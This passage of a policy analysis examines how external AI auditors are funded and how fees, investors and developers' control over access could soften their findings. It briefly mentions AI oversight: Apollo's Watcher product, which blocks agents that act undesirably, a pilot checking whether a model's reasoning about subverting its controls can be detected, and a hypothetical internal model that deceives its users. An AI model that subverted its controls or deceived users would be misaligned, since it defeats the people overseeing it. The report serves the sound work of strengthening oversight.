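OpenAI said in November 2025 that it pays some of its outside testers, either directly or by covering their use of its models, and that no payment depends on the results. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment. Fees are attractive because they grow with the amount of work. A developer that releases twice as many models can pay for twice as many tests, and the testers do not have to persuade a foundation to fund them each time.

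Even when an auditor's fee does not depend on the result, the auditor still wants to be hired again. If a client of the illustrative firm paid in full for an unwelcome report and then did not return, the firm would lose a fifth of its next year's income, and the client would have broken no rule. Evidence from other industries may show whether this pressure changes what auditors write.

The word "assessment" can also cover work that a company would normally buy for itself. OpenAI describes Goodfire's task in the November 2026 programme as monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI was getting the help but thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He seems right about the kind of work, whatever the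 payment terms are. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but a developer that hires specialists to improve its training is buying a service for itself, so the fee should not count as spending on audits.

### Software sales and investors

Apollo Research has moved furthest from donations. It started with them, including a $2,178,700 grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). At the end of 2024, it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million on a recurring basis, and fundraising was taking up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). It was also expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so demand for its tests was growing faster than its secure income.

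In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It raised a first round of investment led by the venture capital firm 50Y and set up a separate team to build products. Donors still fund its governance work and some of its research.

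Apollo's main product, Watcher, lets a company's security team supervise AI agents that write code. One part blocks or redirects an agent when it does something undesirable, and another analyses agents' past actions. Apollo has good commercial reasons to build it, because an extra Watcher customer requires little more than some support and computing, whereas each extra audit in the illustrative budget requires two more person-years. Software can also bring in money while the audit team is idle.

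Watcher's effect on Apollo's independence depends on who buys it. If banks and retailers do, each developer will account for a smaller share of Apollo's income. But Apollo said in January that it would first seek customers "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", a description that fits the developers. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Because Apollo sells monitoring tools, it has a commercial interest in the answer, and the conflict of interest would become direct if OpenAI were a customer or likely to become one. Apollo should say in its reports whether the developer buys Watcher or is discussing a purchase.

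In February 2026 Goodfire announced a $150 million investment round, nearly 70 times the Open Philanthropy grant to Apollo. The round valued the company at $1.25 billion, and B Capital led it, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire sells a platform for examining a model's inner workings, changing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. Its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, which suggests that a company with this expertise can find customers outside the leading developers.

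Audits alone could hardly justify Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit and keeps 10% of its sales as profit, it would need yearly sales of $625 million to be worth that much. That is more than 400 audits a year of the size in the illustrative budget, and there are too few leading developers to order that many. Investors who pay that price must expect Goodfire to sell something else to many more customers, or to be acquired.

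Venture capital can pay for skilled staff and expensive equipment years before customers do, on a scale that no other source in this section matches. Its weakness is that investors eventually want a large profit, and they may also have invested in the companies being examined. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners, for example, have invested in both Goodfire and Anthropic. They could lose more from a damaging Goodfire report on Anthropic than they would gain from the reputation it earned Goodfire.

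### Government contracts

Governments already pay for some of this work. METR has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced AI models. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income. It also lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. Apollo Research said in May 2024 that the same institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had hired it to develop tests for deception.

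The advantage of a government contract is that the company being audited isn't paying the auditor. But these contracts pay for methods and advice, and a one-time fee for designing a test can't fund a continuing audit team at a developer. Governments also change their priorities after elections, and they may want to keep secret any results that bear on national security. An auditor that relies on one large government contract would be as vulnerable to losing its client as one that relies on a large developer, though it would have less reason to please the developer.

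### Fee dependence and the 15% threshold

The international code of ethics for accountants, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, has rules for audit firms that depend heavily on one client for fees. The stricter rules cover clients of wide public interest, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. Once such a client has provided more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board. It must also consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it issues its opinion. The public must also be able to learn of the dependence. After five years in a row above 15%, the firm must normally give up the audit unless there is a compelling public interest in its staying and a regulator or professional body agrees. For other clients, the threshold is 30%, and the duties begin only after five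 years.

Extra checks therefore begin at 15 per cent, and a firm may exceed that threshold for several years. The calculation includes everything the client pays for, so a firm cannot stay below the threshold by calling part of its work consulting. The code does not bind AI evaluators, but AI developers seem closer to banks than to small private businesses in how many outsiders a bad audit could harm.

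Six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 to hire external auditors. A firm that earned all its income from these six in equal shares would get about 16.7% from each, which is above the 15% threshold. If 10% of its income came from elsewhere, each developer's share would fall to exactly 15%. Firms that serve fewer developers would need much more outside income.

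| Developers served equally | Share from each with no other income | Other income needed to reach 15% each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% |

Under a strict 15% limit, the illustrative firm, with five developers paying about $1.3 million each, would need roughly $2.2 million a year from other customers. It might earn this by auditing a hospital's diagnostic system, testing AI agents for a bank or checking models for an insurer. A new firm with only two developers would have to earn 70% of its income elsewhere, making AI auditing a sideline. The limit would thus favour large firms that already have other business and keep out the small specialists who know most about the models. For the next few years, the threshold therefore makes more sense as a trigger for disclosure and outside review than as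 a strict limit.

Even outside review would be awkward in such a small field. METR and Apollo have the skill to check each other's reports before publication, but they work with the same developers and neither would gain from annoying them. The five-year limit works only if another qualified firm is ready to take over. Fee percentages also don't measure the pressure that comes from needing access, which METR faces even though it doesn't depend on fees.

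### Whether donations can grow with demand

Donations grew quickly in 2026. In addition to METR's $71 million, Epoch AI received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October, up from $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch is not an auditor, and the two grants may cover different lengths of time, but the increase suggests that large donors are willing to spend more on outside scrutiny of AI. However, AVERI launched with only a little over half of its fundraising target.

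At the illustrative prices, giving each of six developers four assessments a year as large as Apollo's pilot would cost about $32 million a year in total. The money committed to METR would cover that for a little over two years if METR spent it on nothing else. Stationing 20 assessors permanently at each of the six would cost about $56 million a year, not counting idle time. Donors could afford either programme for a while. The larger difficulty is that they can stop funding it whenever their interests change, even though developers need scrutiny for as long as they train models.

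The money also comes from few places. Coefficient Giving has supported AVERI, Epoch and, under its former name, Apollo. If it changed its strategy, several organisations would lose income at once. One AVERI donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has a business reason to give. It insures AI risks, and it told Brundage's team that it saw audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it was writing. Such an insurer loses money when an auditor is too lenient, so its business interests are closer to the public's than most donors' are.

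Some donors to AI auditors have profited from investing in the companies those auditors examine. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to METR. METR also lists as a funder Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Schmidt co-founded. We can't infer from the 2021 investments what any of them owns now, and people who worry about AI may sensibly invest in a developer and also pay for others to check it. But a donor who still has a stake in Anthropic could lose money if an auditor published a damaging report on the company.

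Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is an invented family in which the father invests in his children's AI company and his charity pays for its evaluation. He goes too far in calling such evaluations "clearly captured", because a shareholding gives a donor a motive to interfere but does not show that the donor interfered. His complaint about disclosure is sound, because readers cannot allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about.

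METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees covers only some of the donors with a financial stake in those developers. METR's *Why donate?* does not mention outside shareholders, so METR would turn away $500 from a junior engineer at Anthropic but accept a far larger sum from a foundation whose founder had invested in the company. METR has still criticised Anthropic's risk report, but the founder may well have more money at stake than the engineer, and readers of the next review would want to know about the investment.

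## Where steady demand for audits could come from

An audit firm can keep its staff only if someone will need another audit next year. A developer that hires an auditor voluntarily can stop at any time, but it has much less freedom to stop if a law requires the audit or if it can't get insurance, investment or large customers without one. In December 2026, most of the known demand for audits of leading developers was voluntary, including the demand created by the White House accord, the broadest promise those developers had made.

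### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors the abilities and behaviour of its own models, and an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

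The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, under which each company would set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by then.

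So the auditors should arrive a month before the standards. They could use January to learn how the company works, but would have no agreed minimum to audit against until the company wrote one. A company that set modest standards might also pass more easily than one that set ambitious ones. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which could eventually solve this problem.

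The accord sets no deadline for finishing the work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report in 2028 without missing any of the agreed dates. The published commitments also don't mention a second audit. An audit firm that hired ten people because of the accord would be guessing that its client would want to continue.

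The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an "auditor or evaluator." The term could cover an accounting firm that has never tested a model or a research group that has never examined a company's management. The auditor's report goes to the board, and the published commitments do not require the company to show it to anyone else. A customer or insurer might therefore know that an audit took place but not what the auditor found.

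Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The task force can still embarrass a company that misses a deadline. That may work well while the White House cares about the subject, but an auditor can't borrow money on the expectation that a president will stay interested.

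A law would be more dependable. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, which amounts to mild support from OpenAI for audit laws. A signatory could agree that some law might make sense one day and still oppose every actual bill. OpenAI's plan for reporting incidents, published in September, would use outside auditors in complex cases, but Curi notes that it is also voluntary.

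### Whom the companies have named

Anthropic has given the clearest answer to where steady demand for audits could come from. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

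OpenAI named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its embedded assessors in November, but has not made clear which of them, if any, is its external auditor under the accord. The choices of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are unconfirmed. METR already appears on two lists and would struggle to serve six companies at once with employee-like access at each.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The point about authority is correct and applies to every voluntary appointment, but the conclusion goes too far. METR has already published an unfavourable review of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic would now have to end the arrangement publicly. That gives METR some protection, though less than a contract that Anthropic could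 not cancel.

### Accenture and other large firms

Accenture's arrangement is much larger than anything the nonprofits have. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations, which include attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

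Investing $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR's donors had committed in total by August 2026. At the illustrative price of $1.3 million per assessment, that yearly sum would buy about 150 assessments. The companies only "expect" to invest this money, and much of it may go on training and tools. Even so, a small firm would struggle to compete for staff against a budget of that size.

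Accenture would pass any test of fee dependence. Its yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of the total, far below the 15% at which stricter rules apply to accountants.

But the companies have other ties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. If its evaluators published a finding that frightened those businesses, the consulting side could lose more than the evaluation side earned. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. A firm whose staff rely on Claude Code does not seem to fully meet that condition.

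Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but it said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet.

Other large firms could follow. Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and accounting firms have the staff, insurance and reputation to sell audits to a board. They would still need technical experts. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. If he is right, a firm of 14 could audit only part of a leading developer, and large firms would have an advantage even without a law that favoured them.

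### Audit duties in law

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside checks on leading developers. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risks", meaning harm on a very large scale. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. According to *AI Audits*, a comparative memo from September 2025, companies following the code write a report on each model and must either include the results of independent outside evaluations and security reviews or explain why they have none.

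That creates some demand, because hiring an evaluator is easier than repeatedly explaining to a regulator why the company hasn't hired one. The code also calls for developers to give evaluators free access for testing, according to Kahn. But a company can leave the code and try to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the provisions on outside evaluation. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

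The AI Act requires outside audits of some high-risk uses of AI. Those audits cover particular products and the quality systems behind them, so they could bring an audit firm other clients without giving it any work at OpenAI or Google.

Four state proposals in the United States included a yearly audit requirement at some point in 2025. Two of them became law without it.

| Place | Who and what | How often | Must the auditor be independent? | Status |
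|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk: evaluations and security reviews | With each model report; security reviews regularly | Yes | Voluntary since July 2025; a company may explain why it has no outside results |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers: compliance with safety rules | Yearly from 2030, in earlier drafts | Yes, in those drafts | Legislators removed the audit on 2 September 2025; the governor signed the bill that month |
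| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers: compliance and internal controls | Yearly, in an earlier draft | Yes, a third party | Legislators removed the audit; the governor signed the bill in December 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 3506 | Large developers: compliance with their own safety protocol | At least yearly | Yes, a "reputable" third party | Still a bill in September 2025 |
| Michigan, HB 4668 | Large developers: compliance with their own safety protocol | At least yearly from 2026 | Yes, a third party with compliance and technical expertise | Still a bill in September 2025 |

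California's law still requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. *AI Audits* suggests that legislators dropped the audit requirements to make the bills easier to pass. Without an audit, a regulator starts from the developer's documents and usually investigates further only after something has gone wrong.

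The Illinois and Michigan bills would create much firmer demand. A developer would have to give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the work and publish the full report within 90 days. It could redact the public version if it justified the redactions, but it would have to keep an unredacted copy for five years and show it to the state's attorney general on request.

Both bills have two weaknesses. First, the auditor would mainly check whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, so a developer could make the audit easier by promising less. Second, the maximum fine is $1 million, less than the illustrative price of one assessment, so paying it might be cheaper than buying a thorough audit. However, the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

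*AI Audits* also outlines a compromise in which regulators could order an outside evaluation after a defined event, such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities. This would direct auditors to where the risk is highest. But it would be worse for an auditing firm's finances, because the firm couldn't predict how many such events would happen each year.

States may not make many more proposals like these soon. Duball reported in September 2026 that Congress was deadlocked, that Trump still opposed federal legislation, and that state legislators were focusing on chatbots and automated decisions.

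### Insurers, investors and customers

An insurer could require an audit without waiting for a legislature. Before quoting a price, it would ask the developer for a recent report from an auditor it trusted. It would base the premium on the report's findings and make a yearly audit a condition of the policy. If the developer skipped one, the insurer could raise the price, refuse to renew or contest a claim. Brundage told Kahn that insurers could make similar demands of ordinary businesses that rely on AI for important work, which would lead those businesses to ask developers for audits.

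Whether an audit is worth buying for an insurer depends heavily on the size of the policy. Suppose an insurer covers losses of up to $500 million and thinks an audit would reduce the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1.5%. Its expected yearly loss would fall from $10 million to $7.5 million, saving more than the $1.3 million cost of the audit. For a $100 million policy, the same audit would save only $500,000 and wouldn't be worth buying. Insurers can only guess at these probabilities, so they may prefer to offer less cover. A rich developer could also go without insurance.

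Brundage said in January 2026 that insurance was "moving quickly" and that AVERI was talking to many insurers. No insurer is confirmed to have made an audit of a leading developer a condition of cover. The closest example is the AI Underwriting Company, the AVERI donor that wants audits to check compliance with its own standards.

Investors have the most influence just before they invest, when they can still refuse. Afterwards they own part of the developer and may lose money if a bad report becomes public. A stock market listing would extend investors' pressure, because executives would have to answer to new shareholders every year. Kahn noted in January that a listed developer without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the US financial regulator if a preventable failure hurt its share price. By September, Anthropic had an IPO prospectus, in which it warned of "significant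 and unpredictable legal claims".

The fear of lawsuits could also discourage audits. A report that finds a serious weakness helps the company fix it, but it also helps a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Its lawyers might reasonably prefer a confidential review that they control to an independent public audit.

Business customers could be a steadier source of demand because new ones keep arriving with the same questions. Software companies already buy security reports such as SOC 2 because large customers ask for them, and one report can satisfy hundreds of buyers. A single bank is unlikely to force OpenAI to admit an auditor, but a developer that wanted to sell to most banks might decide that an audit was easier than arguing with each one.

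Customers' concerns would shape the audit. A bank cares whether a model protects its data and gives reliable answers. It has less reason to pay for a check on whether an unreleased model could help build a biological weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people. An insurer that covered those people's losses would have more reason to ask for that check. Customers could therefore keep an audit firm in business without paying for the audits that matter most to the public.

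### Whether a mandate would keep auditors in business

If a mandate required every leading developer to have an audit every year, auditors would know roughly how much work to expect. A developer that disliked a report could change auditors but could not stop buying audits. Auditors could then hire permanent staff, and lenders could treat future fees as likely income.

If six developers each bought one audit a year at $1.3 million, they would spend about $8 million in total. The illustrative firm of 14 people costs $6.5 million a year to run, so a yearly mandate would support it but leave very little for a competitor. With only one viable firm, a developer could not easily change auditors, and no other firm could replace it if it became too friendly with its clients. A mandate would have to require deeper or more frequent work to support several specialist firms.

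A legal requirement for audits might instead support firms that do less. A developer has a reason to pay for a good audit if it wants to know its weaknesses, but if it only needs a document, it has a reason to buy the cheapest audit a regulator will accept. An audit in which two people spent six weeks reading policies and interviewing managers would cost about $107,000 at AVERI's planned cost per person, or around $150,000 with an allowance for time not billed to clients. If the law accepted their report, the firm charging $1.3 million would have to persuade the client to pay almost nine times as much for an audit that found more problems.

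Detailed rules about audit work would protect better auditors, but they could also favour large firms. Michigan's bill, for example, would require the auditor to employ or contract people with expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models. A consulting company can meet this sensible condition by moving staff between departments, while a group of four former AI researchers would first have to find a compliance partner. *AI Audits* recommends mixed teams, which could let small specialists work under a larger firm, although the larger firm would then control the client relationship and perhaps the final wording of the report. Official accreditation could keep out the weakest auditors, but it would be another fixed cost for a new firm.

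### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City created a market for algorithm audits by law. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An auditor is disqualified if it helped develop or use the tool, or if it has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's seller.

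The required test is narrow. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The auditor does similar calculations for race and ethnicity. The law does not require the employer to change or abandon a tool with a poor ratio. An employer that only needs this calculation has little reason to pay for a wider investigation.

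For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the required notices from 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that considers itself exempt publishes nothing, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law. As a result, nobody can work out from public information how large the market for audits should have been.

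Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. The law left important terms unclear, including "independent auditor", and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. So few interviews cannot show how common these problems were, but they help explain why a legal duty produced so little visible work.

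Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Fines range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, so a large employer may well find it cheaper to risk a fine than to pay for an audit.

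A law on AI developers would avoid the worst of these problems because it would apply to only a handful of famous companies, and people would notice if one of them failed to publish a report. The other problems could easily recur. A legislature could define the audit so narrowly that a cheap firm could complete it with a spreadsheet, or set a fine too small to matter to a developer. The Illinois and Michigan bills would at least let the attorney general read the unredacted report, but the attorney general would need staff who could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

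## How payment and access can bias an auditor

An auditor can depend on a developer even if the developer owns no part of it. In nearly every arrangement so far, the developer has chosen the auditor, decided what it could see, kept some say over what it published, and been free to choose a different auditor the next time. This gives the auditor a reason to soften its findings.

An auditor can favor a developer without lying. It can write "some weaknesses" instead of "serious weaknesses", agree to leave an awkward question out of scope, or hold a doubt until next year's report. Readers would struggle to notice any of this.

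The illustrative audit firm, with five clients each paying about $1.3 million a year, could profit from softening a report. Suppose a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%. That extra risk costs the firm about $390,000 in expected fees the next year. If the firm softens the report and somebody finds out, it might lose all five clients and $6.5 million a year. On those figures, the firm is financially better off being honest only if the chance of discovery is above 6%. Few auditors would do this calculation, and most care about their work for other reasons. But the chance of discovery could easily be below 6% if nobody else has the access needed to repeat the audit.

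### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment changes what auditors report comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative.

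The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules for two years, while the other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Technicians then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

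Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

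Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the new rules did not simply bring in more honest people.

The trial changed selection, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because repeat checks would be the hardest of the three to copy. A technician in Gujarat could re-measure the same chimney with the same instrument. To repeat an audit of OpenAI, a second team would need the same access as the first, and the model might have changed by the time the team arrived. Much of an AI audit also involves judging whether the evidence supports a claim, and two honest teams might disagree.

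Gujarat's auditors also had little public reputation to lose, unlike METR or Apollo, so a gap as wide as 7% versus 59% seems unlikely among today's AI evaluators. It seems more likely in a future market where the law requires an audit and developers shop for the cheapest. The trial also included no auditors whom a plant had chosen but not paid, which is the nonprofits' position with AI developers.

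### Bond ratings after the issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. This is closer to an AI auditor's job than measuring smoke is, because the result is an opinion. Investors used to buy these opinions. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings Moody's and S&P gave to the same set of about 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

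Nobody assigned the payment method at random, and much else changed in the economy in 1974. But a recession should have affected both agencies' opinions of the same bond, so comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's removes much of that problem. It is harder to tell which ratings were right. Moody's was already charging issuers, so agreement with Moody's is not evidence of accuracy, and S&P's earlier ratings might have been too strict.

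Bias is the more likely explanation because S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to bring in larger fees or because it had weaker credit. If the same pattern held in AI, auditors would be most lenient towards their largest clients and the models with the most serious problems.

Outsiders could detect this bias in the 1970s because two agencies had published opinions on the same bonds under different payment rules. AI auditing has nothing comparable yet. METR (unpaid) and Accenture (paid) will both evaluate Anthropic. This could eventually allow a rough comparison if they examine the same models and both publish their findings.

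### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and it went bankrupt the next month. Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002.

Enron provided roughly 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion, so Andersen would have passed a 15% limit on fee dependence, or even a 1% limit. Accenture would also pass, with an expected investment from Anthropic of about 0.3% of its revenue, but the Andersen case shows that passing such a test gives little assurance that an auditor is unbiased.

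Andersen's Houston partners were under more pressure to keep Enron than the firm as a whole. Enron was their office's largest client, and losing it would have hurt them far more. In February 2001, senior partners met to discuss whether to drop Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from the account.

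One scandal cannot show that the fees caused the failure, and studies of many companies have reached different conclusions. *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

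The consulting fees are most relevant to Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Bass's removal matters even for an auditor that takes no money, because it shows what a client can do if it has a say in who works on its audit.

### What OpenAI's assessors agreed to

Members of Transluce's team need OpenAI's approval before work starts. Transluce lists the permitted grounds for refusal as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, and they don't include disliking someone's past conclusions. But an outsider would find it hard to tell if OpenAI had refused someone for that reason and cited confidentiality instead.

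OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors, announced on 16 November 2026, differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Length | Payment from OpenAI | Agreed access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Four months, with six staff | Unconfirmed | Selected public and unreleased models, with some training and monitoring records | Two public reports, which OpenAI may redact |
| METR | Unconfirmed | None | One training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Unconfirmed |
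| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and safety documents | A public report, which OpenAI may redact, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

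Goodfire fits awkwardly in this group, partly because OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it.

A developer can bias a report without pressuring the auditor, by limiting what the auditor sees. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good term because if OpenAI withholds test results, readers will know the report is incomplete, although nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the missing results were bad.

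Contact with employees is even more restricted. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

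Even when a conversation with an employee is approved, Apollo can publish what the employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If Apollo cannot see the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

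This rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken and a public report should not rely on gossip. But it also requires the company to confirm accusations against itself, and asking for confirmation may reveal who made them. OpenAI's employees already had reason to be careful after the dismissals in October.

The restriction on unreleased models seems the most serious of Transluce's terms. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results on that model. If the released models behaved well and the internal one deceived its users, Transluce could report only the good behavior. Readers might then judge OpenAI as a whole by the models Transluce was allowed to report on, which is the abstraction error described by Brundage and colleagues.

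OpenAI has agreed to a partial remedy. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions normally go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee, but Transluce may raise a concern with the committee directly. So at least one group with influence over OpenAI would learn about the deceptive model. The committee is still part of OpenAI's structure, and an auditor that loses its appeal there cannot appeal to anyone else.

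OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods for assessors, but Transluce's announcement doesn't give their length. Such a period can protect OpenAI as well as the public, by stopping an assessor from taking OpenAI's secrets straight to Anthropic. If it also stops a small firm from taking its next client, the firm becomes more dependent on its current one.

### How far this falls short of September's promises

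Transluce says its pilot does not offer the "employee-like access" that Altman promised on 12 September. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI allowed the work voluntarily, but he read the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. He pointed out that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge.

Apollo's experience is the clearest example of how a developer's control over access can lower an assessor's standards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argued that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much less. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During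 AI Safety Pilot* (4 December). Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

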